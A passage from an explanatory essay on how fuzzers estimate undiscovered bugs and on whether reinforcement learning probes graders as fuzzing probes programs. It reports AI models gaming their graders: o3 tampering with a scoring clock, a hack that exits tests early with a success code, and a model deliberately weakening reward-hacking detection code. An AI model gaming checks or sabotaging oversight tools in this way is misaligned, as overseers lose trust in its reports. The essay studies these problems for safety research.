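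Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to an unrecorded species. Marcel Böhme, one of AFLFast's developers, applied it to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), with each run in place of a message and the run's path through the program in place of the group. In one campaign in the paper, the estimated chance that a run would follow a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 8 in 10 million after 24. At 1,000 runs a second, that would be a new path every two and a half minutes at 12 hours and every 21 minutes at 24.

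### From new paths to undiscovered bugs

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug that the campaign has not found. Nobody can measure this directly without knowing which inputs trigger the unknown bugs. But if no input has caused a failure so far, the first failure will be new behavior, so the residual risk is at most the probability that the next input causes new behavior.

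The argument also covers bugs in code that the fuzzer has already run. The Fuzzing Book counts a successful run and a failing run along the same path as two different behaviours, so the first failure on a familiar path is a behaviour not yet seen. In a campaign without failures, this distinction doesn't change the number of behaviours seen exactly once, so the estimate stays the same.

"Failure" here means a failure that the oracle reports. If the document server in the previous section repeatedly sent Alice other people's documents, every request would still count as a familiar, successful run, and the estimate would fall towards zero.

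The estimate can also be zero when there are still new paths to find. On the nested "bad!" program, the simple fuzzer that starts from "zzzz" has about a 6 in 10 chance of never hitting the letter "b" in its first 500 runs. If that happens, all 500 runs take the same path, so no path has turned up exactly once and the formula gives zero. The real chance of a new path on the next run is still 1 in 1,024.

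The formula can also give answers that are far too high. If testers count blocks of code instead of whole paths, one run can reach many new blocks at once. Lee and Böhme give the example of an imaginary program where most runs go through 20 to 30 blocks, but a rare route goes through about 1,000. The fuzzer first takes the rare route on its hundredth run.

| Runs so far | Blocks seen exactly once | Good-Turing estimate | Runs that include such a block | Newer estimate |
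|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

The Good-Turing estimate can exceed 1, as 10.21 does, because with blocks it measures how many new blocks the next run will show on average, not the chance that it will show any. The newer estimate divides the number of runs that include at least one once-seen block by the total number of runs. Lee and Böhme adapted it from a method inspired by the structure of classical Chinese poems, in which many characters tend to occur together. On eight programs from FuzzBench, its typical error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. A tester who stopped when the estimated risk fell below a set level would waste about a seventh as much time using the newer estimate. Good-Turing's overestimates make a program look riskier than it is, so they waste computing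 time but don't create a false sense of safety.

### A search that improves as it runs

Another error can make a program look safer than it is. The formula assumes that the odds of generating each input stay the same from run to run. That is true of a black-box fuzzer like Miller's, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes the odds whenever it saves a seed. While "zzzz" is the only seed, the simple fuzzer has no chance of producing "bad!" on its next run. Once it has saved "bzzz", "bazz" and "badz", the chance is 1 in 4,096.

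During a greybox fuzzing campaign, the probability of finding a particular error rises, so an estimate based on earlier runs may be too low for later ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias and introduces two families of estimators to correct for it. Lee and Böhme's method also assumes that the odds stay fixed, but when they tried it on greybox fuzzing, its error was up to ten times smaller than the Good-Turing estimate's.

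Some testers may prefer a simpler stopping rule. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of ending a campaign once it covers fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to decide where to spend computing time, but it doesn't measure risk. A fuzzer can cover a line without ever giving it the value that makes it fail, as with FFmpeg's slice counter.

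### Twice the machines for one more bug

A developer whose fuzzer has stopped finding bugs could also run it on more machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied what this would achieve, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran libFuzzer on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, without the seeds supplied by the projects, and on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. They also ran AFL on six larger programs, including FFmpeg.

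"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" reports that finding more vulnerabilities in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If finding one more bug in a day takes twice as many machines, finding two more takes four times as many, and finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many. On a chart where each step along the bottom doubles the number of machines, the number of extra vulnerabilities rises in nearly a straight line, which accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in the tests on known vulnerabilities.

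Using more machines greatly shortens the time needed to find the same bugs again. Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines would need less than a minute to reproduce the crashes that took one machine almost six hours. This also helps attackers, because anyone with many machines can quickly rediscover a bug that took a lot of computing power to find, before users install the fix.

The researchers simulated hundreds of machines by recording ordinary campaigns and dividing the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if every machine shared its seeds with the others instantly. The method therefore guarantees that 512 machines find in about 42 seconds the same bugs that an ordinary campaign finds in six hours. The researchers measured only the effect of running longer, and each doubling of a campaign's length brought roughly the same number of new bugs. Real machines would do worse than the simulation.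 In a smaller experiment, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share seeds gained little more from running in parallel than 32 black-box fuzzers did.

The likely reason is that a few bugs are common and very many are rare. Suppose a program has one bug that random inputs trigger once in a million runs, another once in two million, another once in four million, and so on. Each time the fuzzer doubles its total runs, it finds about one more bug on average. Böhme and Falk simulated a black-box fuzzer on bugs with roughly this pattern and got curves much like the measured ones. The rule would not hold if all the remaining bugs were equally rare or only one remained.

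The time a fuzzer needs can vary widely even among known vulnerabilities. LibFuzzer found the one in c-ares, a library for looking up internet addresses, in under 20 seconds in all 20 runs. It never found the ones in Little CMS and in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on the screen, in 20 runs of up to six hours on each program. Someone who didn't know about the HarfBuzz vulnerability could have taken 120 hours without a crash as a good sign.

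A quiet period may also end. For AFL on libxml2, additional coverage rose suddenly, so the researchers extended those campaigns to three months. They found two straight lines instead of one, with the later one steeper, so extrapolating from the early weeks would have predicted too little coverage. In contrast, on Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, going from eight machines to 64 added no coverage over 45 minutes.

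Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines would find at most about five more. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with five million machines finds a new bug at about 15 per cent or less. This is hard to reconcile with their own rule, under which five bugs from a hundredfold increase in machines come to about three-quarters of a bug for each doubling. An attacker with a modest advantage probably has better odds than they suggest.

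These figures assume that the fuzzer stays the same while the number of machines changes. Aschermann, who worked on RedQueen, replied to the paper on Twitter that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude. RedQueen made one such improvement by copying magic values instead of guessing them.

### An attacker does not draw at random

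Suppose a fuzzer runs a program five million times on inputs drawn independently and in the same way, and no run fails. If each run had a probability p of failing, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)<sup>5,000,000</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 divided by five million, or 6 in 10 million. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that.

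Suppose the program is the version of "bad!" that compares all four letters at once. If the fuzzer draws four random bytes each time, the true failure rate is 1 in 4.3 billion, well below the limit. About one in 860 campaigns of five million runs would find the bug. But someone who reads the program can crash it on the first attempt by typing "bad!".

The two results don't conflict, because the limit of 6 in 10 million describes inputs drawn the way the fuzzer draws them, while an attacker can choose one that fails. By Anthropic's count, testing tools had run FFmpeg's faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, which a frame with 65,536 slices triggers. The statistics suit what Anderson and Needham call Murphy's computer, where nobody picks the worst input on purpose. Even there, ordinary files rarely look like a fuzzer's, so users may see a higher or lower failure rate.

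*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explicitly limits its estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency. It suggests that a certification company could set a maximum residual risk for different kinds of software, and that the certificate should list the conditions under which its guarantee holds. Such a certificate would be useful against people who download AFL and run it for a week, but it would not cover someone who reads the source code or runs a better fuzzer.

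A different harness can also change the result. Google (2024) describes a flaw in cJSON, a library that reads JSON data. A person had already written a harness for one function, yet a harness written by a language model found a new vulnerability in the same function. Google explains that different flags and configurations can trigger different behaviour, which line coverage doesn't show. An estimate from the older harness would have applied only to the inputs and settings that harness used.

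### What other methods found in Firefox

When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, one way to test how much it missed is to search the same program by another method and count the bugs found. Mozilla's security team fuzzes the Firefox browser continuously and also inspects its code by hand. In 2025, it shipped about 20 to 30 security bug fixes in a typical month. According to Mozilla, the number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April.

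Of those 423 fixes, 271 were for bugs that Mozilla found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview while first evaluating the model. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. About a third of the 111 also came from Mythos Preview but went into other releases, a third came from other language models, and a third from other techniques such as fuzzing. Language models therefore accounted for roughly four in five of the month's fixes, and fuzzing for at most about 37 of them.

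Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger them, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases these ratings on symptoms, such as a use-after-free error reported by AddressSanitizer, and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such bug with enough effort, without building an exploit to check. A single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs websites in restricted processes called sandboxes, and an attacker needs another bug to get out.

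The model's reports were also unusually reliable. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, describes the test for memory errors in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026): "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". If the model's test case did not trigger it, the system prompted the model to keep working. Mozilla counted fewer than 15 false alarms, mostly cases where the model had changed a setting that a real attacker couldn't.

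For memory errors, then, the model had the same oracle that a fuzzer uses. It found bugs that fuzzers could have recognised but had not triggered. Mozilla's examples show why some are hard to reach by random changes:

- A 15-year-old bug in the `<legend>` element, which labels part of a web form, depends on a limit on nested function calls, on properties that a script adds to an object, and on the timing of memory clean-up.
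- A 20-year-old bug in XSLT, a language for transforming documents, needs a function to call itself again while it is still running. The inner call moves a table in memory, and the outer call then uses the old address.
- One test case pretends to be a malicious address server and makes the browser switch from one network protocol to another.
- Another sends thousands of certificate fingerprints to lengthen the moment during which two processes can interfere with each other.

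The XSLT bug is old enough to have survived every fuzzing campaign Mozilla ever ran. Another listed bug was in the part of the JavaScript engine that compiles WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages. Mozilla says internal and external researchers had fuzzed that code extensively.

Not all 271 bugs are evidence against fuzzing. To look for ways out of the sandbox, the model could modify the code of the sandboxed process, as if an attacker already controlled it. An ordinary harness that only loads web pages wouldn't send the messages that a modified process can. Mozilla also writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that some parts of the code are harder to fuzz than others, which leaves coverage uneven. The monthly figures count fixes, so part of the jump comes from the work of more than 100 people who contributed code to the April campaign.

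Mozilla's own results give reason to doubt its conclusion that bugs are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". Claude Opus 4.6 examined Firefox earlier in 2026, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The next model then found 271 more. When a fuzzer or a language model stops finding bugs, that is evidence of what that search can reach, and other bugs may remain. Mozilla's stronger argument is that it has seen no bug an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This suggests that nothing in the code is beyond understanding, but it doesn't show how many bugs remain.

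Firefox also has some protection that doesn't depend on finding every bug. In JavaScript, objects inherit properties from shared objects called prototypes, and researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering prototypes in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each case. Mozilla's logs show that the model tried this route many times and the change stopped it every time. The developers know why these attacks fail, which they would not know from a long fuzzing run without crashes.

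### A fuzzer and a language model on the same engine

Firefox's total mixes new bugs with a backlog that had built up over decades. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, gives a more even comparison of two tools that look for bugs in new changes to V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, usually starts testing a change within a few hours. BigSleep uses a language model to review new changes once a day and write test cases for the bugs it suspects.

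The result depends heavily on what one counts. These are the figures for April to September 2026:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports filed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The first row includes many BigSleep reports about faulty settings with little effect on security, and the second includes many duplicates from Fuzzilli. In one case, Google's reporting system filed a Fuzzilli crash on 11 May and closed it the same day because the crash no longer happened. Most likely, another report had described the same bug under a slightly different crash signature, and a developer had just fixed it. Groß therefore kept only reports mentioned in at least one fix, and dropped those that developers had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour.

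Only about 25 per cent of the reported bugs overlapped between the tools. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, his team estimated the overlap at roughly 60 per cent. Either way, a substantial share of vulnerabilities could be found by only one approach, and he recommends that software makers use both.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many bugs both tools missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A small overlap between the catches suggests a large population. If a quarter of all the distinct bugs in the third row were on both lists, the same calculation gives about 100 bugs in total, about 36 of which neither tool found. If the share was 60 per cent, the total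 is about 54, and both tools missed about three.

This calculation is not in Groß's post, and it gives too wide a range to support a firm conclusion. It also assumes that a bug one tool finds easily is no easier for the other to find. That is unlikely, and if some bugs are hard for both, the true number missed is higher. But even the low figure covers only six months of changes to an engine that two Google systems examined every day.

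In a 2023 talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith said that fuzzing has trouble finding concurrency bugs, which appear only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. A fuzzer can produce the right input many times without the right timing. A run that doesn't fail then counts as a success of a kind already seen, so the Good-Turing estimate is particularly unhelpful for timing bugs.

### Making a program hard to fuzz

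A developer can also make a fuzzer stop finding bugs without fixing any. Two papers from 2019 describe techniques for this, called anti-fuzzing. The techniques are meant to keep outsiders from easily searching for vulnerabilities in programs that a company distributes only in compiled form. The company keeps an unprotected copy for its own fuzzing.

*Fuzzification* (Jung, Hu and colleagues) describes three techniques that make a program harder to fuzz. The program runs deliberately slow code on paths that ordinary users rarely take, such as the handling of malformed files. Most of a fuzzer's inputs are malformed, so it spends most of its time there, while users hardly notice. The program also contains many meaningless jumps that depend on the input. The fuzzer records these as new coverage and fills its corpus with useless seeds. Finally, some of the program's comparisons and data movements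 take forms that tools based on symbolic execution handle badly.

In tests on real programs, fuzzers discovered 70.3 per cent fewer paths and 93 per cent fewer crashes in the protected versions. On LAVA-M, the set of small programs with artificial bugs that RedQueen's developers also used, fuzzers found 67.5 per cent fewer bugs. The crash figure probably exaggerates the effect, because one bug can cause many crashes. The bug figure is more informative, and the protected programs still contained every inserted bug.

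*AntiFuzz*, by Güler, Aschermann and colleagues, attacks the same assumptions and one more, that a fuzzer can tell when a program has crashed. The protected program catches its own crashes and exits normally. It also replaces comparisons with constants by comparisons of their hashes, so a tool like RedQueen has no useful value to copy. With all the protections on, the fuzzers in the paper's LAVA-M tests found practically none of the bugs, and the protections slowed ordinary use only negligibly.

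Anti-fuzzing makes attacks more expensive. By Böhme and Falk's calculation, if a program runs ten times slower, an attacker needs ten times as many machines to find the same bugs in the same time. But it also stops independent researchers who would have reported what they found, and it doesn't stop an attacker who already has a working input. Anyone who fuzzed the protected program and applied the Good-Turing formula could get a reassuringly low estimate of the remaining risk, even though the code had the same flaws as before.

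## Does training an AI system probe its safeguards as a fuzzer probes a program?

Some forms of AI training resemble fuzzing because they generate many attempts, score each one and build on those that score well. If the scoring has a flaw, the search may find it even though nobody intended it to. But training differs from fuzzing in several ways, and some of these differences make training riskier.

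The relevant form of training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted by the training program to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use this on language models that have already learned to predict text. In a typical exercise, the model writes a program, a grader runs tests on it, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests are a safeguard against faulty programs. Reward hacking means getting the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

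### The two searches side by side

In the simplest method, the training program draws an answer from the model at random, following the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. It then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by this amount:

η × (R − b) × ∇ log p(answer)

R is the reward and b is the usual reward, so the bracket is positive if the answer did better than usual. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the same answer more likely, and η is a small constant that keeps the step short. How the answer earned its reward affects the formula only through R.

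| | Coverage-guided fuzzing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What proposes candidates | Random changes to stored inputs | The model itself, drawing from its own probabilities |
| What the search keeps | Inputs that reach new edges or new hit-count ranges | Changes to the weights that make high-scoring answers more likely |
| What counts as failure | A crash, a sanitizer report or a broken assertion | A low reward |
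| Who aimed the search | A tester or attacker looking for flaws | A developer teaching a skill |
| What happens to a flaw | A person receives the input and can repair the program | The model exploits it more often |

Fuzzing researchers noticed the resemblance years ago. By 2018, one team had connected libFuzzer to a reinforcement-learning system whose neural network read the current input and chose the next kind of mutation.

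Coverage and reward lead to different searches. AFL records each edge as new only once, so a second input that gets past a check in the same way adds nothing, whereas a grader gives the same reward each time a model repeats an exploit. Training therefore concentrates on whatever works best, somewhat like the fuzzers that kept only inputs with the highest total coverage. This suggests that training is a poor way to list a grader's flaws, because a model that has learned one reliable exploit will seldom produce others. That is an inference from the two rules, but it would explain why a grader with several flaws can appear to have only one.

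The most important difference is in the last row of the table. AFL puts crashing inputs in a separate folder for a person to examine, and those crashes don't change how it mutates inputs. Training has no such folder, so a successful exploit appears in the records as a correct solution unless somebody reads the answers.

Fuzzing and training also respond differently to mistakes that their checks can't recognise. When the imaginary document server sent Alice someone else's file, AFL detected no crash and no new edge, so it discarded the input. If a grader accepts a wrong program during training, the model receives a full reward, which reinforces the mistake.

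Developers can restore the repair step by looking for flaws in the grader and fixing them before they train on it. One framework searches for these flaws with methods borrowed from fuzzing. It generates misleading answers, scores each with both the grader and a stricter version, and records where the two disagree, a form of differential testing. Somebody still has to write the stricter version.

Reinforcement learning can also be used to find flaws on purpose. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* proposes training a system this way to find failures in the simulators that engineers use to test control software. The reason for using the method is its tendency to exploit flaws, which is a nuisance when the aim is to teach a skill.

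### Loopholes found without intent

Digital evolution is the AI research method most similar to fuzzing. A program makes random changes to a population of simulated creatures or other programs, scores the results and copies the best. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Joel Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' accounts of experiments that had produced unexpected results.

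In one experiment, the aim was to evolve simulated creatures that could move quickly. Some grew tall and fell over, which gave them speed without walking. Other cases came from a tool that repaired bugs by randomly deleting, copying and moving lines of code. The tests for a faulty sorting program checked only that its output was in order, and one "repaired" version passed by returning an empty list, which has no items out of order. In another task, the test compared the program's output with a stored file of correct output. One variant deleted the file and printed nothing, and the test accepted this as a match.

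These systems had no representation of cheating, or even of the test. Random edits produced variants, which were then selected by score. Researchers remembered and submitted these stories because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such exploits happen but not how often.

Real evolution gives a similar result. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay on AI alignment, describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. Some populations ate more of their eggs and young, rather than restraining their breeding as one might have hoped, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade explained that a population can stay small in many ways, and selecting for low numbers doesn't favour the one the experimenter had in mind.

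The best-known case in reinforcement learning is a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent circled in one spot, hitting targets as they reappeared, and scored 20 per cent higher than human players without finishing the race. OpenAI ran the experiment, and Net Literacy's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2020) reposts its account.

Designers often use intermediate rewards like these because an agent rewarded only at the finish line may never reach it by chance. Laf-intel's compiler solves the same problem for fuzzers by splitting one hard comparison into four easy ones. But the rewritten program still accepts exactly the same inputs, while the points for targets changed what counted as a good race. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards can avoid this change if they take a particular form. Roughly, the agent gains points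 for getting closer to the goal and loses them again for moving away, so a boat going round in circles would earn nothing.

### What current models do

A language model has read a great deal of code, so it starts from a much better position than a program that makes random edits. There is fairly direct evidence that training teaches such models to exploit graders.

*Steering RL Training* is an experiment with coding problems that had a deliberate loophole: the model could define the function that evaluated its own answer. *Steering RL Training* reports these results on test problems:

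| Model | Answers that hacked the reward |
|---|---|
| Before this training | About 0% |
| Trained without the loophole | About 0% |
| Trained with the loophole | About 79% |

The two rows of zeros show that neither confusion over the problems' wording nor training on the same kind of problem made the model override the function. The behaviour came from training with the loophole open. In another 14 per cent of its answers, the last model solved the problem correctly and still defined an evaluation function, so it attempted the hack about 93 per cent of the time. This may be because, as in the formula above, an update reinforces the whole answer, including parts that were not needed for the reward.

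That loophole was planted, but in June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported similar behaviour in models that other companies had trained for general use. OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 per cent, on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the clock that the scoring code used to time the program. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, o3 hacked the reward in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7 per cent. METR thought the rates differed probably because o3 could see the scoring code on RE-Bench but not on HCAST.

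METR's figures show that the habit can appear on tasks set by someone other than OpenAI. METR measured o3 after its training, so the figures don't show which exploits OpenAI's graders had rewarded.

In a November 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to hack coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable. One of the hacks ends the test program early with the code that signals success, so that every test seems to have passed. As the model learned to use the hacks, it also began to misbehave in other settings. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the code in 12 per cent of runs. When they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this exercise, it still hacked but misbehaved much less in other ways.

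Training stores what a model learns in the same weights that produce the rest of its behaviour, so an exploit learned on one grader can change what the model does elsewhere. Fuzzing has no similar effect, because finding an overflow in one image decoder does not make a fuzzer more likely to find one in the next. The experiment was set up to make hacking easy to learn, however, so the 12 per cent is not an estimate for commercial models.

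### Does the pressure need an adversary?

These cases bear on whether people working on AI safety should think like security engineers. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they should in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Coral, a security professional who speaks for Yudkowsky, imagines a system that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10<sup>2,400</sup> possible inputs. Suppose 10<sup>100</sup> of them make the system misbehave and a billion inputs arrive every second. If the inputs are chosen without regard to which ones cause trouble, the system will not misbehave before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the system may still find a bad input.

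Amber, Coral's listener, concludes that the difficulty comes from facing an intelligent opponent. Coral corrects her: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." She argues that a system is in danger whenever some force systematically selects for unusual outcomes.

Coverage-guided fuzzing supports this correction better than the dialogue's own example does. Starting from "hello", a fuzzer with no understanding of the system produced a JPEG image, which random inputs would practically never do. But the argument has a limit, because optimization finds only what its signal leads towards. The same kind of fuzzer could test FFmpeg for years without producing the frame with 65,536 slices.

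Yudkowsky recommends avoiding any search that would harm you if it succeeded. He compares hiding a password file with storing only hashes of the passwords, so that a thief who reads the file still can't log in. Hiding the file works only if every search for it fails. By this standard a fuzzer is acceptable, because testers want it to find flaws and run it on a copy of the program. Training with an exploitable grader is not, because each successful exploit changes the system that the developers plan to use.

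*Security Mindset* (2022), by a security professional who writes as elspood, draws similar lessons from more than 20 years of attacking and defending software. Every year elspood tested one organisation and reported the same flaw, which let him put his own code into its web pages. The organisation always responded with a more complicated filter for his last attack instead of changing how its pages handled text. Developers who respond to each reward hack by forbidding that particular trick would be making the same mistake. In the comments, though, elspood calls alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways", and he can imagine people solving it before software security.

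Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejected the comparison in a long reply to Yudkowsky in 2023. He argues that machine learning behaves unlike security. For example, swapping neighbouring layers of a neural network does little harm, while swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. His main argument is that a defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it, whereas the mathematics of training will not change to defeat a method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time. Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that a badly trained AI could itself become an adversary, but he denies that this makes the work of giving an AI good values adversarial from the start.

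In the discussion that followed, Pope wrote that building an AI that doesn't game its specification is the right problem to work on. He thought researchers had already made enormous progress on it, mostly by starting from large models that had learned from text how to generalise sensibly. A reader replied that although training isn't trying to trick anyone, it still searches possible programs for one that scores well, so developers have to reason about what that search will find.

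The two sides are partly counting different things. If 99 per cent refers to complete training runs, Pope is right, because one bad run doesn't make the next one worse. If it refers to answers within a run, the other 1 per cent can grow. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's answers hack the grader and always pass, that its honest answers pass 20 per cent of the time, and that in each round the model learns to imitate exactly the answers that passed. The ratio of hacks to honest answers then rises fivefold each round. The share of hacks goes from 1 per cent to 5, 20, 56, 86 and 97 per cent in five rounds, so a grader that was almost always right becomes almost always wrong, even though nothing has adapted to the defence. Real training takes smaller steps, and the honest success rate would change too, but the direction is the same.

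Pope's answer to such cases is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he doesn't say this is easy. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how accurate graders can be. That is a practical question, and the experiments with loopholes show only what happens when graders aren't accurate enough.

### Only some safeguards come under pressure

In the example above, the hack spread because it passed five times as often as an honest answer. If honest answers had passed 95 per cent of the time, the odds of a hack would have risen by only about 5 per cent a round. Hacks would have made up 1.3 per cent of answers after five rounds and taken about 90 rounds to reach half. If honest answers always passed, the share of hacks would not have grown. So the pressure on a check depends on how much the score rises when the model breaks it, and one would expect the most hacking on tasks that the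 model can't yet do.

Many safeguards don't affect the training score. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry instructions, and the model trains only on coding problems with the filter switched off. Training gives no reward for getting past the filter, just as edge coverage gives AFL no reward for trying a new padding value in GitHub's web server. The model may still get past the filter by accident, or because of something it learned for another reason.

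A coverage-guided fuzzer counts the first input to pass almost any check as new coverage, whatever code lies behind it. Training puts pressure on fewer checks, because it rewards getting past a barrier only if doing so leads to a higher score. For example, training on a coding exercise would reward getting around a network restriction if the answers were online, but not otherwise.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) takes this reasoning to its conclusion and argues that the word "hacking" is misleading, because the model is very good at finding the maximum of the reward function and the people who wrote the function don't like where the maximum is. On this view the fault is in the specification. The security engineer and the critic of the security analogy could both accept that, although they would still have to work out how to write a better one.

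### An exploit that the model never tries

The formula for updating the weights uses only answers the model has produced. If the model never produces an exploit, reward cannot directly reinforce one, much as a fuzzer that never guesses a magic value gets no coverage feedback from the code that value guards.

The arithmetic is similar too. Suppose training draws a million answers. An exploit that turns up once in 100,000 answers will probably appear about ten times, and each appearance makes the next a little more likely. An exploit that turns up once in 100 million answers has a 1 per cent chance of appearing at all.

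Exploits with several steps are even harder to find. If one takes four unusual steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance, the model will complete it about once in 100 million attempts. AFL found the four characters of "bad!" quickly because it saved its progress after each one. A grader that reports only pass or fail gives no credit for the first three steps, so here reinforcement learning is closer to random guessing than to AFL. Adding rewards for intermediate steps would help the model learn the task, and possibly the exploit as well.

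Some evidence suggests that models do get stuck in this way. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and a secure grader for comparison. Some of the exploits only require putting a particular string in the answer, which amounts to a magic value. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba were very slow to learn to hack unless the instructions explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

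Asking has the same effect as giving a fuzzer a dictionary, as do the documents in Anthropic's experiment, which told the model about the hacks before training began. Models can get such hints even if developers don't supply them on purpose, because the text they learn from includes plenty of discussion of how to cheat on tests.

However, the comparison with magic values fails in one respect, because a neural network generalises, whereas a fuzzer that has found one magic value is no closer to finding another. EleutherAI trained models on one set of exploits and tested them on new ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models hacked significantly more often on the new exploits whether or not the researchers asked them to hack, while the Qwen models did so only when asked. So training that reinforces one behaviour can make a related one more likely, even if the model has never tried it, though the size of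 this effect differs between models.

Someone who sees no hacking early in a run therefore has the same problem as a tester whose fuzzer has stopped reporting crashes. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate the chance of an exploit while exploits are still too rare to appear unaided. The researchers train a copy of the model to produce exploits, then give the original model the beginning of the reasoning that the copy writes before an exploit. They count how often the original model exploits the grader, and use importance sampling to weight each result by how likely that model was to begin that way without help. Early in training, the method underestimates the true rate by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate at that stage isn't reassuring.

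### When the searcher can read the check

AFL can't read the program it attacks. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on how hackers think, treats this as an advantage. It groups fuzz testing with equation solvers and evolutionary AI as processes that are "so dumb to begin with" but good at finding unreasonable inputs and reward hacks in the long run. Because these processes have no idea how a system is meant to be used, they may find ways around its safeguards that a person would overlook. The essay also describes a lock whose master key can be worked out one cut at a time, like a password guessed letter by letter. AFL would suit this kind of problem well, since each correct guess can be confirmed before the next.

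This describes the sorting program that returned an empty list, but not o3 altering a clock. A model that reads the scoring code can work out in one attempt which change would raise its score, without feedback on partial success. It can plan all four steps of the exploit together, so the exploit no longer depends on four independent accidents. The calculations above treated proposals as random draws, so in this case an exploit will appear sooner than they predict. METR's two figures, 30 per cent with the scoring code visible and 0.7 per cent without it, fit this explanation, though the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

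Training can also reinforce the reasoning that led to an exploit, including steps such as checking how the grader works, if that reasoning was part of the rewarded answer. A model might then learn to look for exploits in general, which may be why some of EleutherAI's models also used exploits they had not seen. This is an inference, and the experiment doesn't distinguish it from simpler explanations.

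A reasoning model may also know that its designers would object. When METR described the trick with the clock to o3 and asked ten times whether the trick followed the user's intention, o3 answered no every time. *Institutional Design* says that a model has no real way to know which solutions people dislike. That is true of a random editor, and perhaps of a model at the moment it receives a reward, but o3 could tell when asked. Pope's hope that models will learn from human text what people mean seems half fulfilled, because o3 had learned what the user meant but its training had not made it act accordingly.

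*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* gives an example of where this could lead. Suppose developers train an extremely capable AI programmer, rewarding working code and penalising any security vulnerability they detect. Sooner or later it writes a program with a vulnerability they can't detect and gets the full reward. Training then reinforces undetectable vulnerabilities while discouraging the rest. The essay concludes that developers should treat such training as adversarial even if nobody involved is hostile, because the system can learn that their assumptions are false.

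A commenter on the essay objects that this learning isn't always the cause of the harm. A nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without understanding anything, and an intelligent system may notice a false assumption and do nothing about it, or even tell its operators. The hidden vulnerability is also a thought experiment, and the reward favours it only if insecure code is easier to write than secure code or otherwise scores better. If both score the same, the reward pushes training neither toward the flaw nor away from it.
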